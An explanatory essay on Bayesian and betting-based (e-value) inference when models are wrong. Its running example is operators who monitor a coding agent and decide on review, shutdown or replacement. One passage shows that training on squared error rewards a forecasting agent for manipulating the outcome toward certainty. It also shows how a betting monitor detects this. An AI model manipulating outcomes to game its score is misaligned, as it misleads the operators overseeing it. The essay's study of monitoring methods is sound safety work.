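More data corrects a bad prior. Suppose the coding agent's operators consider only pass rates of 0.9 and 0.7 and start out 99.9% sure of 0.9, but the true rate is 0.7. The evidence for 0.7 grows by about 17% with each patch, so after about 45 patches they will consider 0.7 more likely.

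More data may not help an agent whose model is wrong. Suppose half of the patches are easy and pass 90% of the time, and the other half pass 70% of the time, so the true overall pass rate is 0.8. The operators cannot tell the two kinds apart. If they consider only 0.9 and 0.7 as possible rates and start with even odds, then after 8,000 of 10,000 patches pass, their odds in favor of 0.7 will be about e^187 to 1, and they will go on forecasting 0.7. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that a prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot repair a wrong model. The agent's stated uncertainty also becomes unreliable, so a range that should contain the best parameter value 95% of the time may contain it much less often.

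Bayesians have a partial defense. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that, under certain conditions, the posterior settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in relative entropy, which here is 0.7. Bayes' rule also has a justification that does not require a true hypothesis. As Jewson explains, the posterior is the set of weights that minimizes

average log loss of the hypotheses on the data + relative entropy of the weights from the prior.

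An agent that accepts this as the right measure of good beliefs can keep using Bayes' rule with a model it knows is false. But in large models the posterior can stay far from the best hypothesis for a very long time.

### When easy data mislead

Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, demonstrated this with linear regression, which models a number Y as a weighted sum of inputs plus random noise. Their agent could use up to 50 inputs and did not know how many mattered. It assumed the noise had the same variance everywhere, and its prior favored formulas with few inputs.

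The agent's model included the correct formula for Y, 0.1 × (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄). Each data point was generated in one of two ways, chosen by a fair coin toss. In the first, the inputs were random and Y followed the formula with a noise variance of 1/20. In the second, all the inputs and Y were exactly 0, which fits the formula perfectly.

Instead, the agent gave most of its weight to formulas with far more than four inputs. Its predictions had large squared errors, much larger than it expected. It recovered only after seeing a lot of data, and took much longer with 100 possible inputs. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited inputs, but their experiments cannot prove this. When they removed the zero points and set the noise variance to 1/40 everywhere, the same agent did very well.

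The zero points cause trouble because the noise is uneven. If many complicated formulas all predict roughly 0 when the inputs are 0 but disagree elsewhere, their combined forecast is confident at 0 and uncertain elsewhere. This matches the data better than any single formula with constant noise. Bayes' rule scores each group of formulas by the log loss of its combined forecast, so the complicated groups score better even though their individual formulas are poor. This can happen only if some mixture of the agent's hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one.

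A betting argument shows how strong the evidence against the model was. If the agent's prior and model are right, the probability that its combined forecasts beat the true hypothesis by K units of log loss is at most e^−K. In one run, these forecasts beat the best hypothesis in the model by more than 30 units after about 90 data points. A Skeptic who used them to bet against that hypothesis would have multiplied its capital by more than ten trillion.

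Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they deliberately chose data that would produce the failure, and the effect is weaker if the zero points have a little noise. Other standard methods of choosing a formula, including several forms of cross-validation, also did badly, so the failure is not limited to Bayesian methods. In a longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) concede that ordinary Bayes is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. This agrees with the log-loss bound for Bayesian mixtures, which holds however wrong the model is. The agent fails at predicting Y with small squared errors and at knowing how large its errors will be.

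### Making each observation count for less

The remedy that Grünwald and van Ommen propose is to raise the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate:

new weight of θ is proportional to (prior weight of θ) × (likelihood of θ)^η.

If η is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and if η is 0, the agent learns nothing. The coding agent's 14 passes in 20 patches favor a pass rate of 0.7 over 0.9 by a factor of 21.6. With η = 1/2, the factor falls to √21.6, or about 4.6, so operators who started undecided between the two rates would give 0.9 a probability of 18% instead of 4%.

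The reason for raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 is clearest when data are duplicated. If patches come in batches of ten that always pass or fail together, the ordinary likelihood includes each batch's result ten times, and setting η = 1/10 corrects this exactly.

The right η is rarely so obvious. Grünwald and van Ommen choose it with a method called SafeBayes:

1. For each candidate η, go through the data in order. Before each outcome, calculate the weights from the earlier data.
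2. Find each hypothesis's log loss on the outcome, and average these losses using the weights.
3. Add up the averages over all the data, and choose the η with the lowest total.

The second step averages the losses, not the forecasts. Suppose an agent splits its weight evenly between a hypothesis that gives an event a 0.9 chance and one that gives it a 0.1 chance. The average forecast is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69 whether or not the event happens. But the average of the two losses is 1.20, so SafeBayes penalizes an agent whose bad hypotheses happen to combine into a good forecast. In the regression experiments, scoring the average forecast left η too high, although it would be the more natural choice for a Bayesian.

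A low enough η works because it removes a misleading incentive. Let θ\* be the best hypothesis in the model. The requirement is that, under the true distribution,

the expected value of (likelihood of θ / likelihood of θ\*)^η is at most 1, for every θ.

This is the condition for an e-value, so no bet of this form against the best hypothesis is profitable on average. In the example with a true pass rate of 0.8, the best hypothesis is 0.7. With η = 1, a bet on 0.9 against 0.7 multiplies capital by 9/7 on a pass and 1/3 on a failure, so the average multiplier is 0.8 × 9/7 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.10. The bet is profitable on average even though 0.7 is closer to the truth. It stops being profitable when η falls below about 0.13. When the condition holds for every θ, the calculation is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating in a different model that contains the truth, so the usual convergence theorems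 apply, but learning can take about 1/η times as long.

In the regression experiment, SafeBayes quickly found the four inputs that matter. It needed about twice as many data points as an agent with a correct model, which is reasonable because half the points carried almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes. It can't solve every problem caused by a bad model, according to the supplementary material to the 2017 paper.

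*Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) extends the method to a broader family of models, including logistic regression, which forecasts yes-or-no outcomes. It proves that for some values of η the agent's beliefs concentrate around the best approximation even if the assumed noise is badly wrong, as long as extreme outcomes are exponentially rare. It also gives examples on real data where the method substantially outperforms ordinary Bayes.

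*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) applies the idea to network models, which place each member of a network at a point in space and assume that nearby members are more likely to be connected. Real networks often violate this assumption. For example, a popular member may have dozens of friends who don't know each other, and a flat map has no room to place them all near that member but far from one another. For each of six real networks, including a karate club and a group of dolphins, the best η was between 0.1 and 0.3. In flat space, the chosen values of η reduced log loss by an average of 15.6% and squared loss by 11.6% compared with ordinary Bayes.

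The 15.6% is somewhat inflated, because Labarthe chose each η for having the lowest log loss on these same predictions. The candidates included η = 1, which is ordinary Bayes, so the result could not have been worse than ordinary Bayes. The 11.6% is better evidence, because squared loss did not affect the choice. Unlike the original SafeBayes, Labarthe's algorithm scores the average forecast, so its success does not test the step that mattered most in the regression. The algorithm is also slow, because it refits the model for every learning rate, geometry and block of data. Some of the fits did not converge.

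### When the best hypothesis is not good enough

SafeBayes leads an agent to the best single hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still forecast badly. If 8,000 of 10,000 patches pass, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the odds in favor of 0.7 from e^187 to e^19. The odds still grow without limit, so the agent will eventually be certain of 0.7 and will never forecast 0.8. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) makes the general point that this kind of cautious updating has the same long-run limit as Bayes' rule.

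They study a different rule, which averages beliefs instead of weakening the likelihood:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian posterior.

The weight γ shrinks as data accumulate, for example as 1/n after n observations. For a finite set of hypotheses and independent observations from a fixed source, the agent's forecasts provably converge to those of the *mixture* closest to the truth. In the example, the agent's belief settles at one half for each pass rate, and it forecasts 0.8. If γ stays constant, the beliefs never settle, but for small γ they are near the best mixture most of the time.

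This averaging rule can do worse than Bayesian updating if the agent needs to know which hypothesis is true. In one of their examples, a signal points to the true state of the world two thirds of the time, but the agent thinks it does so nine times in ten. A Bayesian becomes certain of the true state, while the averaging agent gives it a probability of only 17/24. If the agent misreads the signal as pointing the other way, the Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while the averaging agent still gives the true state a probability of 7/24.

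The two remedies treat mixtures in opposite ways. For forecasting patches, the mixture was better than any single hypothesis, but in the regression, a mixture had large squared errors despite its low log loss. A developer therefore needs to know how the agent's forecasts will be used before choosing between the two remedies.

Another option, described by Jewson, is to replace log loss in the updating rule with a loss suited to the task, such as the number of wrong classifications. The developer again has to choose a learning rate, because multiplying every loss by 10 doesn't change which action is best but makes the updated beliefs far more confident. The resulting beliefs are also suited to only one loss, and operators may not know in advance what decisions they will face.

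### A risk bound that tolerates a bad prior

Grünwald (2023), in *The E-Posterior*, offers a summary of the evidence that works with any loss. The agent needs an e-value S_θ against each parameter value θ, such as each possible pass rate. The *e-posterior* of θ is 1/S_θ, which is small when the evidence against θ is strong. It is not a probability, and its values need not add up to 1. If action a loses L(θ, a) when θ is true, the action's risk bound is

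R(a) = the largest value of L(θ, a) / S_θ over all θ.

The agent chooses the action with the lowest bound. An infra-Bayesian agent also considers the worst case, but it gives full weight to every distribution in its credal set, whereas here evidence against a parameter value reduces that value's influence.

Suppose skipping review has an expected loss of 1 per patch if the agent's pass rate is 0.9, and 10 if it is 0.7. Reviewing a patch has a loss of 3 either way. The operators again start out 99.9% sure that the pass rate is 0.9, and then 14 of 20 patches pass.

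One way to get e-values is to bet according to the prior, so that S_θ is the probability of the data under the prior mixture divided by their probability under θ. The data are 21.6 times as likely under 0.7 as under 0.9, so they are 0.999 + 0.001 × 21.6 = 1.02 times as likely under the mixture as under 0.9. The e-value is 1.02 against 0.9 and 1.02/21.6 = 0.047 against 0.7, so the e-posteriors are 0.98 and 21.2.

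| Action | Loss if the rate is 0.9 | Loss if the rate is 0.7 | Bayesian expected loss | E-posterior bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip review | 1 | 10 | 1.2 | 212 |
| Review | 3 | 3 | 3 | 64 |

The Bayesian agent still assigns a probability of only 2% to a rate of 0.7, so it skips the review, while the e-posterior agent carries it out. If the rate is 0.7, the Bayesian agent loses 10, more than eight times what it expected to lose.

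The proof of the guarantee takes three steps. Suppose θ is the true parameter value and losses are never negative. Since R(a) is the largest of the ratios, it is at least L(θ, a)/S_θ. Therefore L(θ, a)/R(a) is at most S_θ. The expected value of S_θ is at most 1 when θ is true, so

the expected value of (actual loss / bound) is at most 1.

The argument uses the prior only to choose the bets. The result is useful when operators can adjust the stakes, for instance by choosing how many patches to handle in the same way. If they always keep (stakes × bound) at or below a limit fixed in advance, their expected loss will also stay within that limit. This guarantee is an average over all the data they might have seen, so the loss after these particular 20 patches may exceed the bound.

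The bounds of 212 and 64 are useless as estimates, because no action here can lose more than 10. They are still valid, but the bad prior made them looser than the 19 and 5.7 that an even prior would have given. The bad prior didn't affect the decision, because the mixture's probability for the data appears in every e-value, so changing the prior multiplies both bounds by the same factor. This agent will skip reviews only when the data favor 0.9 by more than 10 to 3, which would happen after five passes in a row at the start.

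Ignoring the prior is a mistake when the prior is good. If the operators got their 99.9% from the records of thousands of similar agents, skipping the review has an expected loss of 1.2, and the e-posterior agent wastes 1.8 per patch by insisting on one.

### Stakes that change after the data are in

People often decide what is at stake only after they see the evidence. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) gives the example of a vaccine trial where the authorities plan to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the vaccine works. The evidence turns out to be unexpectedly strong and the virus is spreading faster, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40.

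Suppose the coding agent's operators face a similar choice after an alarm. If the agent is in fact sound, reviewing all its work loses 20, taking it offline loses 100, and replacing it loses 500. The operators want the expected loss from acting against a sound agent to be at most 1. They might choose the most drastic response for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1. A sound agent's p-value is below 0.05 with probability 0.05, below 0.01 with probability 0.01, and so on (ignoring the fact that patches come in whole numbers). The expected loss is therefore

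0.04 × 20 + 0.008 × 100 + 0.002 × 500 = 2.6,

which is well above the limit. The rule also fails if someone else looks at the data and then offers the operators only one response. Suppose the manager proposes only a full review when the p-value is above 0.02, only replacement when it is at most 0.001, and only taking the agent offline when it is in between. Under their rule, the operators take the agent offline only if the p-value is at most 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.03 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 500 = 2, still twice the limit. With more options, it can grow without limit.

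With e-values, the operators choose the most drastic response whose loss, if the agent is sound, is no larger than the e-value. This limit holds whatever the data and whoever sets the options. A sound agent's e-value averages at most 1, so the loss from acting against it also averages at most 1. The monitor's e-value of 21.6 justifies a full review but not taking the agent offline.

Operators can choose the error level α after seeing the data if they count a false rejection at level α as a loss of 1/α. The e-value limits the average loss over all cases in which the hypothesis is true, counting 0 when they don't reject. If they fix α beforehand, this reduces to the usual error rate. If they instead see an e-value of 21.6 and then announce a rejection at the 4.6% level, it does not follow that only 4.6% of such announcements are wrong.

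Chugg, Lardy and colleagues (2026), in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing*, asked whether anything other than an e-value could do this job. They call a test *admissible* if no other test with the same protection against false rejections detects false hypotheses at least as well in every case they consider, and better in some. They found that every admissible test is a function of an e-value. Each dataset determines the largest loss that the test would risk by rejecting a true hypothesis. If the test is safe when someone else sets the stakes, this loss averages at most 1, so it is an e-value.

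The theorem is less helpful in choosing *which* e-value to use. If the stakes can depend on the data in any way, then under mild conditions almost every test whose e-value averages exactly 1 is admissible, including some that catch few bad agents. If the stakes don't depend on the data, the conditions for admissibility are stricter, and with a single fixed loss they lead back to the classical most powerful test. Most of these results also concern testing one exact hypothesis against another, such as 0.9 against 0.7.

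Bayesians can change the stakes freely too, as Chugg and colleagues acknowledge, since they just recalculate the expected loss. But that calculation can be badly wrong if they chose the prior for convenience. *The E-Posterior* gives an extreme example in which someone estimates the mean of normally distributed data with a flat prior, and the stakes equal the number of observations. The Bayesian's expected loss is then always 1. But if data collection stops as soon as the estimate is far enough from the true mean, the actual loss can be as large as one likes. A Bayesian could object that only someone who knows the true mean could stop at that moment, and that the decision to stop is itself evidence. The problem could still arise for agents that work with people or programs that know more than they do.

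### What if no parameter value is true?

The main objection to the e-posterior is that the proof of its guarantee assumes that some θ in the model is true. Grünwald states this assumption explicitly, so the guarantee covers bad priors but not wrong models.

In the coding example, suppose the loss from skipping review rises by 0.45 for each percentage point that the pass rate falls below 0.9, which gives the same losses of 1 and 10 as before. The operators consider only 0.9 and 0.7, with an even prior, but the true rate is 0.4. Skipping then loses 23.5, which exceeds the bound. With an even prior, no e-posterior can exceed 2, so the bound for skipping is at most 2 × 10 = 20, however many patches fail.

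The problem is worse in the regression experiment, where the combined forecasts had beaten the best hypothesis by more than 30 units of log loss by the 90th data point. An e-posterior built from the same prior would have multiplied any loss under that hypothesis by less than e^−30, so the agent would have ignored the hypothesis it most needed to consider.

One reply is that operators can also bet against the model as a whole. If the true pass rate is 0.4, a bettor who guesses this multiplies their capital by 20 in about 16 patches when betting against the 0.7 hypothesis, and sooner when betting against 0.9. The operators then know they need a better model, but someone still has to guess what is wrong with the old one, and the agent has to act in the meantime.

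A stronger reply is to use e-values that assume less. Suppose the monitor records the share x of its tests that each patch passes, which can be anything from 0 to 1. It wants to test whether the average share is 0.9 without assuming anything else about how x varies. It can use the bet

payoff = 3 − (20/9)x.

This pays 7/9 if every test passes and 3 if none does, as in the original game. If the average of x is 0.9, the average payoff is 3 − 2 = 1, whether every patch passes about 90% of its tests or nine in ten pass them all and the tenth passes none. Since the payoff is also never negative, it is an e-value. Grünwald notes that Ian Waudby-Smith and Aaditya Ramdas had already studied the reciprocals of e-values for averages of bounded outcomes.

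The operators can bet in this way against every average from 0 to 1. If they spread the money evenly over all rates, as the uniform bettor did, and 14 of 20 patches pass completely while the others fail completely, the bound is about 44 for skipping review and 12 for reviewing. With only 0.9 and 0.7 in the model, the bounds were 19 and 5.7. The new bounds are a little more than twice as high, but the agent makes the same choice, and its guarantee now covers a true rate of 0.4 or any other value.

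The delay can be longer when the tester knows something useful about the outcomes. Suppose a sound agent never passes less than 85% of the tests on a patch, and this agent passes exactly 70% each time. A tester who knows the 85% figure can reject the agent after one patch, while the monitor above gains a factor of 1.44 per patch and takes nine patches to reach 20.

Even these e-values assume that the next outcome has the same expected value whatever has happened so far. If a library update lowers the pass rate tomorrow, a bound based on last month's patches may be too low. The regret bounds for defensive forecasting avoid this assumption, but they compare the agent only with a fixed set of rivals.

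Outcomes that depend on each other break the assumption too. Suppose a sound agent passes 90% of its patches overall, but in batches of ten that pass or fail together. The monitor that bets on 0.7 triples its capital with each failure, so it raises an alarm if either of the first two batches fails. The chance of a false alarm within 20 patches is therefore 19%, although the threshold of 20 is supposed to keep it below 5%. The operators can restore the guarantee by betting once per batch, but they would then need about 195 patches, instead of about 20, to catch an agent whose true pass rate is 0.7.

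## Rare disasters, feedback and one-off choices

Rare failures delay a betting monitor even more than batches that pass or fail together do. More data may not solve the problems that arise when an agent's forecasts change the outcomes, or when an agent faces a choice only once.

### Failures too rare to wait for

Suppose a developer claims that an agent with access to a company's database will destroy data in one run out of 100,000, but the true rate is one in 10,000. The best bettor bets at the true rate. Each failure multiplies its capital by 10, and each safe run multiplies it by 0.9999/0.99999, or about 0.99991. The average growth of its log capital per run is

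D = 0.0001 × ln 10 + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.99999) ≈ 0.0001403.

By the detection-time formula, an alarm at the 5% level takes about

ln 20 / D ≈ 2.996 / 0.0001403 ≈ 21,000 runs.

The agent will destroy data about twice in that time. The first failure multiplies the bettor's capital by at most 10, so this bettor always needs at least two failures to reach 20. Because the capital overshoots 20, the true average wait is somewhat longer, but still under 38,000 runs.

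A bettor can raise the alarm at the first failure by paying 1 for a ticket that pays 20 if any of the first 5,129 runs fails. At the claimed rate, the chance of such a failure is 5%. But even at the true rate, there is a 60% chance that none of those runs fails and the bettor loses its stake. Bets on a higher failure rate lose money during safe runs, so the alarm cannot come before the first disaster.

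Operators can instead ask for evidence of safety before they deploy the agent. To reject every failure rate of one in 10,000 or more, a bettor stakes everything on each run being safe. Its capital reaches 20 times its starting value after 29,956 runs without a failure. For self-driving cars, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) takes one fatal event per 100 million miles as the rate of an average human driver. To reject that rate and every higher one, the same bet would need about 300 million miles without a fatal event.

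A Bayesian can give an answer before any test. Operators who consider the claimed and true rates equally likely assign a 36% probability to at least one disaster in the first 10,000 runs, and may refuse access on that basis. But 1,000 safe runs multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by only 1.09, so their answer depends mostly on their prior for a long time.

Few people can justify a complete prior over such small rates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which asks an assessor for only a partial belief, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is at most one in 100,000". It then finds the prior that fits this belief and gives the least favorable conclusion. Here, that prior puts 80% of its weight on exactly one in 100,000 and the rest just above the limit that the assessor wants to rule out. If that limit is one in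 10,000, the assessor needs this many safe runs:

| Initial confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Safe runs needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

An assessor who starts at 95% needs no runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that high initial confidence could reduce the testing of autonomous vehicles to a feasible amount. The assessor then has to defend that confidence with other evidence, such as the record of an earlier version.

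Poor records can undermine even a cautious prior. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car's planned movement is safe or needs an intervention. In their example, the monitor makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions: two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A coarser log might record only four failures, without separating the two kinds. They found that assessors who try to use such data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

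Testers can save much more time by creating the dangerous conditions themselves. Suppose the database agent can destroy data only when a connection drops, and a connection drops in one run in 1,000. The developer's claim then implies a 1% chance of data loss after a dropped connection, while the true chance is 10%. If testers drop the connection in every simulated run, the best bettor needs about 21 runs instead of 21,000.

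*Importance sampling* uses the same idea to estimate failure rates. If the simulator drops the connection in half of all runs, which is 500 times the normal rate, each loss counts for 1/500. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adapts the method to systems that take many actions in sequence and can fail in several quite different ways. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) builds a statistical model of where a system fails and uses it to choose the next simulation. Both Bayesians and betting theorists can use these methods, but the results depend on the simulator. If it leaves out the condition that causes the real disaster, neither the 21 runs nor the estimated rate will reveal the problem.

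### Forecasts that change what they predict

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people react to them. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of research on forecasts that influence outcomes, gives traffic as an example. If a service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it and make the prediction false. Content recommendations can instead be self-fulfilling.

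The betting game allows a forecast to affect the outcome, because Reality sees the forecast before choosing it. Suppose an agent announces 0.7 and the announcement makes the event's probability 0.7. A ticket that costs 0.7 and pays 1 if the event happens is still a fair bet, so Ville's inequality still limits false alarms.

But a forecast can pass every test and still do harm. Suppose the operators cancel any task that the coding agent gives less than a 0.2 chance of success. The agent announces 0 for 100 tasks, 80 of which would have succeeded if run. The operators cancel all 100, so none succeeds. Skeptic can buy tickets on success at a price of 0, but no ticket pays, so Skeptic makes no money against the forecasts. A Bayesian who learns only from forecasts and outcomes will also become confident that such tasks fail. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*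 (2023) studies forecasts that guide treatment and finds that whether a forecast confirms itself depends on the direction of the treatment's effect.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always achieve calibration when their forecasts affect outcomes, even if outcomes react abruptly to small changes in the forecast. The forecaster runs an algorithm such as defensive forecasting for n rounds, then forecasts each new case with a rule picked at random from the n it used. For a fixed, finite list of suitable tests, the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

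Perdomo also gives an example of how bad these forecasts can be. An event happens with probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and with probability p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it is right on average, and passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. But its average squared error is about 0.25, essentially the worst possible in this example. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce the error to 0.01.

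Judging forecasters by how long they survive Skeptic's bets would favor the coin-tossing forecaster, which is the wrong choice here. If the forecast is always 0, tickets are free, so Skeptic can make an unlimited profit the first time the event happens, which takes 100 rounds on average. The coin-tossing forecaster would last about 15,000 rounds, even if Skeptic noticed that the event happens 51% of the time after one forecast and 49% after the other. Squared error is not a sufficient guide either. If the event is a patch passing, announcing 1 makes 99% of patches pass and announcing 0 makes 99% fail, but both forecasts have the same squared error.

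Comparing the forecaster with its rivals on past data does not reveal the problem. Perdomo proves that if a forecaster is calibrated against a class of rivals, none of them has a lower squared error on the outcomes that the forecaster's own forecasts produced, but the rivals' forecasts would have produced different outcomes, which the past data do not include.

Rewarding accuracy can also encourage manipulation. In a model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), a forecast f moves the event's probability from p to αf + (1 − α)p. Suppose p is 0.6 and α is 0.5. If the agent announces 0.6, its expected squared error is 0.24. If it announces 1, the probability rises to 0.8 and the expected error falls to 0.20. Training on squared error would therefore reward the agent for pushing the event toward certainty. A betting monitor would catch this agent, because the monitor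 could sell tickets at a price of 1, which never loses money and makes a profit whenever the event does not happen. In this example, 0.6 is the only forecast that gives the monitor no expected profit.

When forecasts affect outcomes by changing what people do, the agent can give a separate forecast for each action. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about Covid-19. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half, and there will be many cases unless they impose it. Any single forecast is therefore wrong, but a forecaster can correctly announce a probability of 1 without distancing and 0 with it. Similarly, the coding agent could announce a 0.8 chance of success if the operators continue a task and 0 if they cancel it.

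### Bets that nobody can settle

Conditional forecasts are harder to check because people see the result of only one action. If the operators always cancel a certain kind of task, nobody finds out how often it would have succeeded. Skeptic can buy a ticket that pays if the task succeeds and refunds its price if the task is cancelled, but Skeptic will always get the refund.

The operators can make the test work by continuing some of these tasks at random. Suppose the agent gives each task a 0.1 chance of success if continued, but the true chance is 0.8. The best bettor needs an average of about three continued tasks to reach a capital of 20. If the operators continue 5% of the tasks, reaching that capital takes about 60 tasks in total.

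Decision markets face the same problem. In such a market, traders forecast the result of each available action, and a decision maker uses the prices to choose one. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the action with the best forecast can reward traders for lying.

Suppose fix A works with probability 0.7 and fix B with probability 0.8, but the market prices are 0.3 and 0.75. A trader who knows the true probabilities earns the reduction in squared error from changing a price, but only for the fix that the company tries. If the trader reports both probabilities honestly, the company tries B, and the trader's expected profit is (0.8 − 0.75)² = 0.0025. If the trader instead reports 0.6 for B, the company tries A, so the false report about B is never tested and the expected profit is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16.

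The usual remedy is to give every action some chance of being chosen, and to divide each payment by the probability of the chosen action. If the company tries the worse-looking fix 5% of the time, payments for that fix are 20 times as large. The trader's expected profit is then 0.1625 for honest reports and 0.1225 for the lie. The drawback is that the company must sometimes try a fix that it expects to be worse. *Securities Based Decision Markets* points out that the company can limit this loss by giving the better actions high probabilities. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses decision markets to train groups of artificial agents.

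Other papers try to reduce the amount of random choice. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) uses other experts' forecasts in place of the outcome nobody sees. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a decision maker with several competing forecasters can exclude from its random choice the actions it would be unwilling to try even if it knew the true probabilities, and still get honest forecasts for the others.

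When an action might cause a disaster, operators should not test it in random trials or let an agent learn about it through Oesterheld and colleagues' auction. Instead, they have to reconstruct what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. As Salako and Muhammad point out, a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that the car needed to brake. Analysts can simulate the alternative from data logged before the intervention, but the result depends on how they model the car and other road users.

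A Bayesian can calculate whether a harmless trial is worth running. Suppose a successful task is worth 10 and running it costs 2. The operators are 90% sure that the tasks they cancel would succeed 10% of the time, and they give a 10% chance that the success rate is 80%. They expect to lose 0.3 by running one of these tasks as a trial. But if the higher rate is right, they would gain an average of 6 on every later task, so a few trials are worthwhile if many tasks remain. Without trials, the operators can't learn which rate is right, because cancelled tasks produce no outcomes.

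### When there is only one case

Suppose the coding agent has to move a company's customer records to a new system, once, and gives the move a 0.9 chance of success. A bettor can multiply its capital by at most 10 if the move fails and at most 1.11 if it succeeds. Shafer explains in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (2010) that a bettor usually needs a run of events to get rich. Shafer therefore treats a single case as part of an imagined sequence of similar events with similar probabilities. A probability of 0.9 then means that nobody will greatly multiply their money by betting against such forecasts.

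This works only if the agent can find a suitable sequence. Shafer says in his 2008 talk *Using game-theoretic probability for probability judgment* that if no single sequence of earlier cases is the obvious choice, "we must go outside probability theory to weigh evidence". The forecaster also needs to learn how earlier cases turned out, because the promise of good forecasts applies to repetition with feedback, as Shafer explains in his 2010 talk *Betting interpretations of probability*.

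Shafer recommends Dempster–Shafer theory for weighing evidence. He developed the theory from Arthur Dempster's work from the 1960s, and it lets a person leave some belief uncommitted. *What is risk?*, another of Shafer's talks from 2008, gives the example of two independent witnesses, each reliable with probability 0.7. A reliable witness's statement is true, while an unreliable witness may say anything. Joe says that Glenn paid for his coffee, and Bill says that Glenn didn't.

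The witnesses can't both be reliable, which rules out a case with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The remaining 0.51 consists of 0.21 that only Joe is reliable, 0.21 that only Bill is, and 0.09 that neither is. Dividing each by 0.51 gives a belief of 0.41 that Glenn paid and 0.41 that he didn't, with the remaining 0.18 supporting neither conclusion.

The calculation still relies on repetition, since the 0.7 presumably comes from experience with similar witnesses. It also assumes that hearing what the witnesses said reveals nothing about their reliability except that they can't both be reliable. Shafer acknowledges that such judgments are sometimes clearly wrong. Critics also objected that Dempster–Shafer theory had no betting justification like the Dutch book argument. Kerkvliet and Meester (2017) have since provided one in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*.

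A Bayesian can reply that de Finetti's prices and Savage's axioms apply to a single decision, without any real or imagined sequence. An agent has to act even when the evidence is poor, and Dempster–Shafer beliefs may not determine what it should do. In the example, they allow any probability from 0.41 to 0.59 that Glenn paid, so they don't determine which side of an even bet to take. A Bayesian would need a prior, and if unreliable witnesses are equally likely to say that he paid or that he didn't, the two statements cancel and leave that prior unchanged.

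The Bayesian can also assign probabilities to which sequence is the right guide. Suppose 98% of all earlier moves of company records succeeded, but only 70% of those as large as this one. Making a backup means a loss of 1, and a failed move without a backup means a loss of 10. If the operators think the two records are equally likely to be the right guide, the chance of failure is 0.16, so skipping the backup has an expected loss of 1.6. They should make the backup unless they are more than about 71% sure that the broader record is the right guide. This calculation gives them a definite choice and shows how far their judgment would have to change to reverse it. But how much weight to give each record is still their own judgment, and the only outcome that could test it comes after the move.
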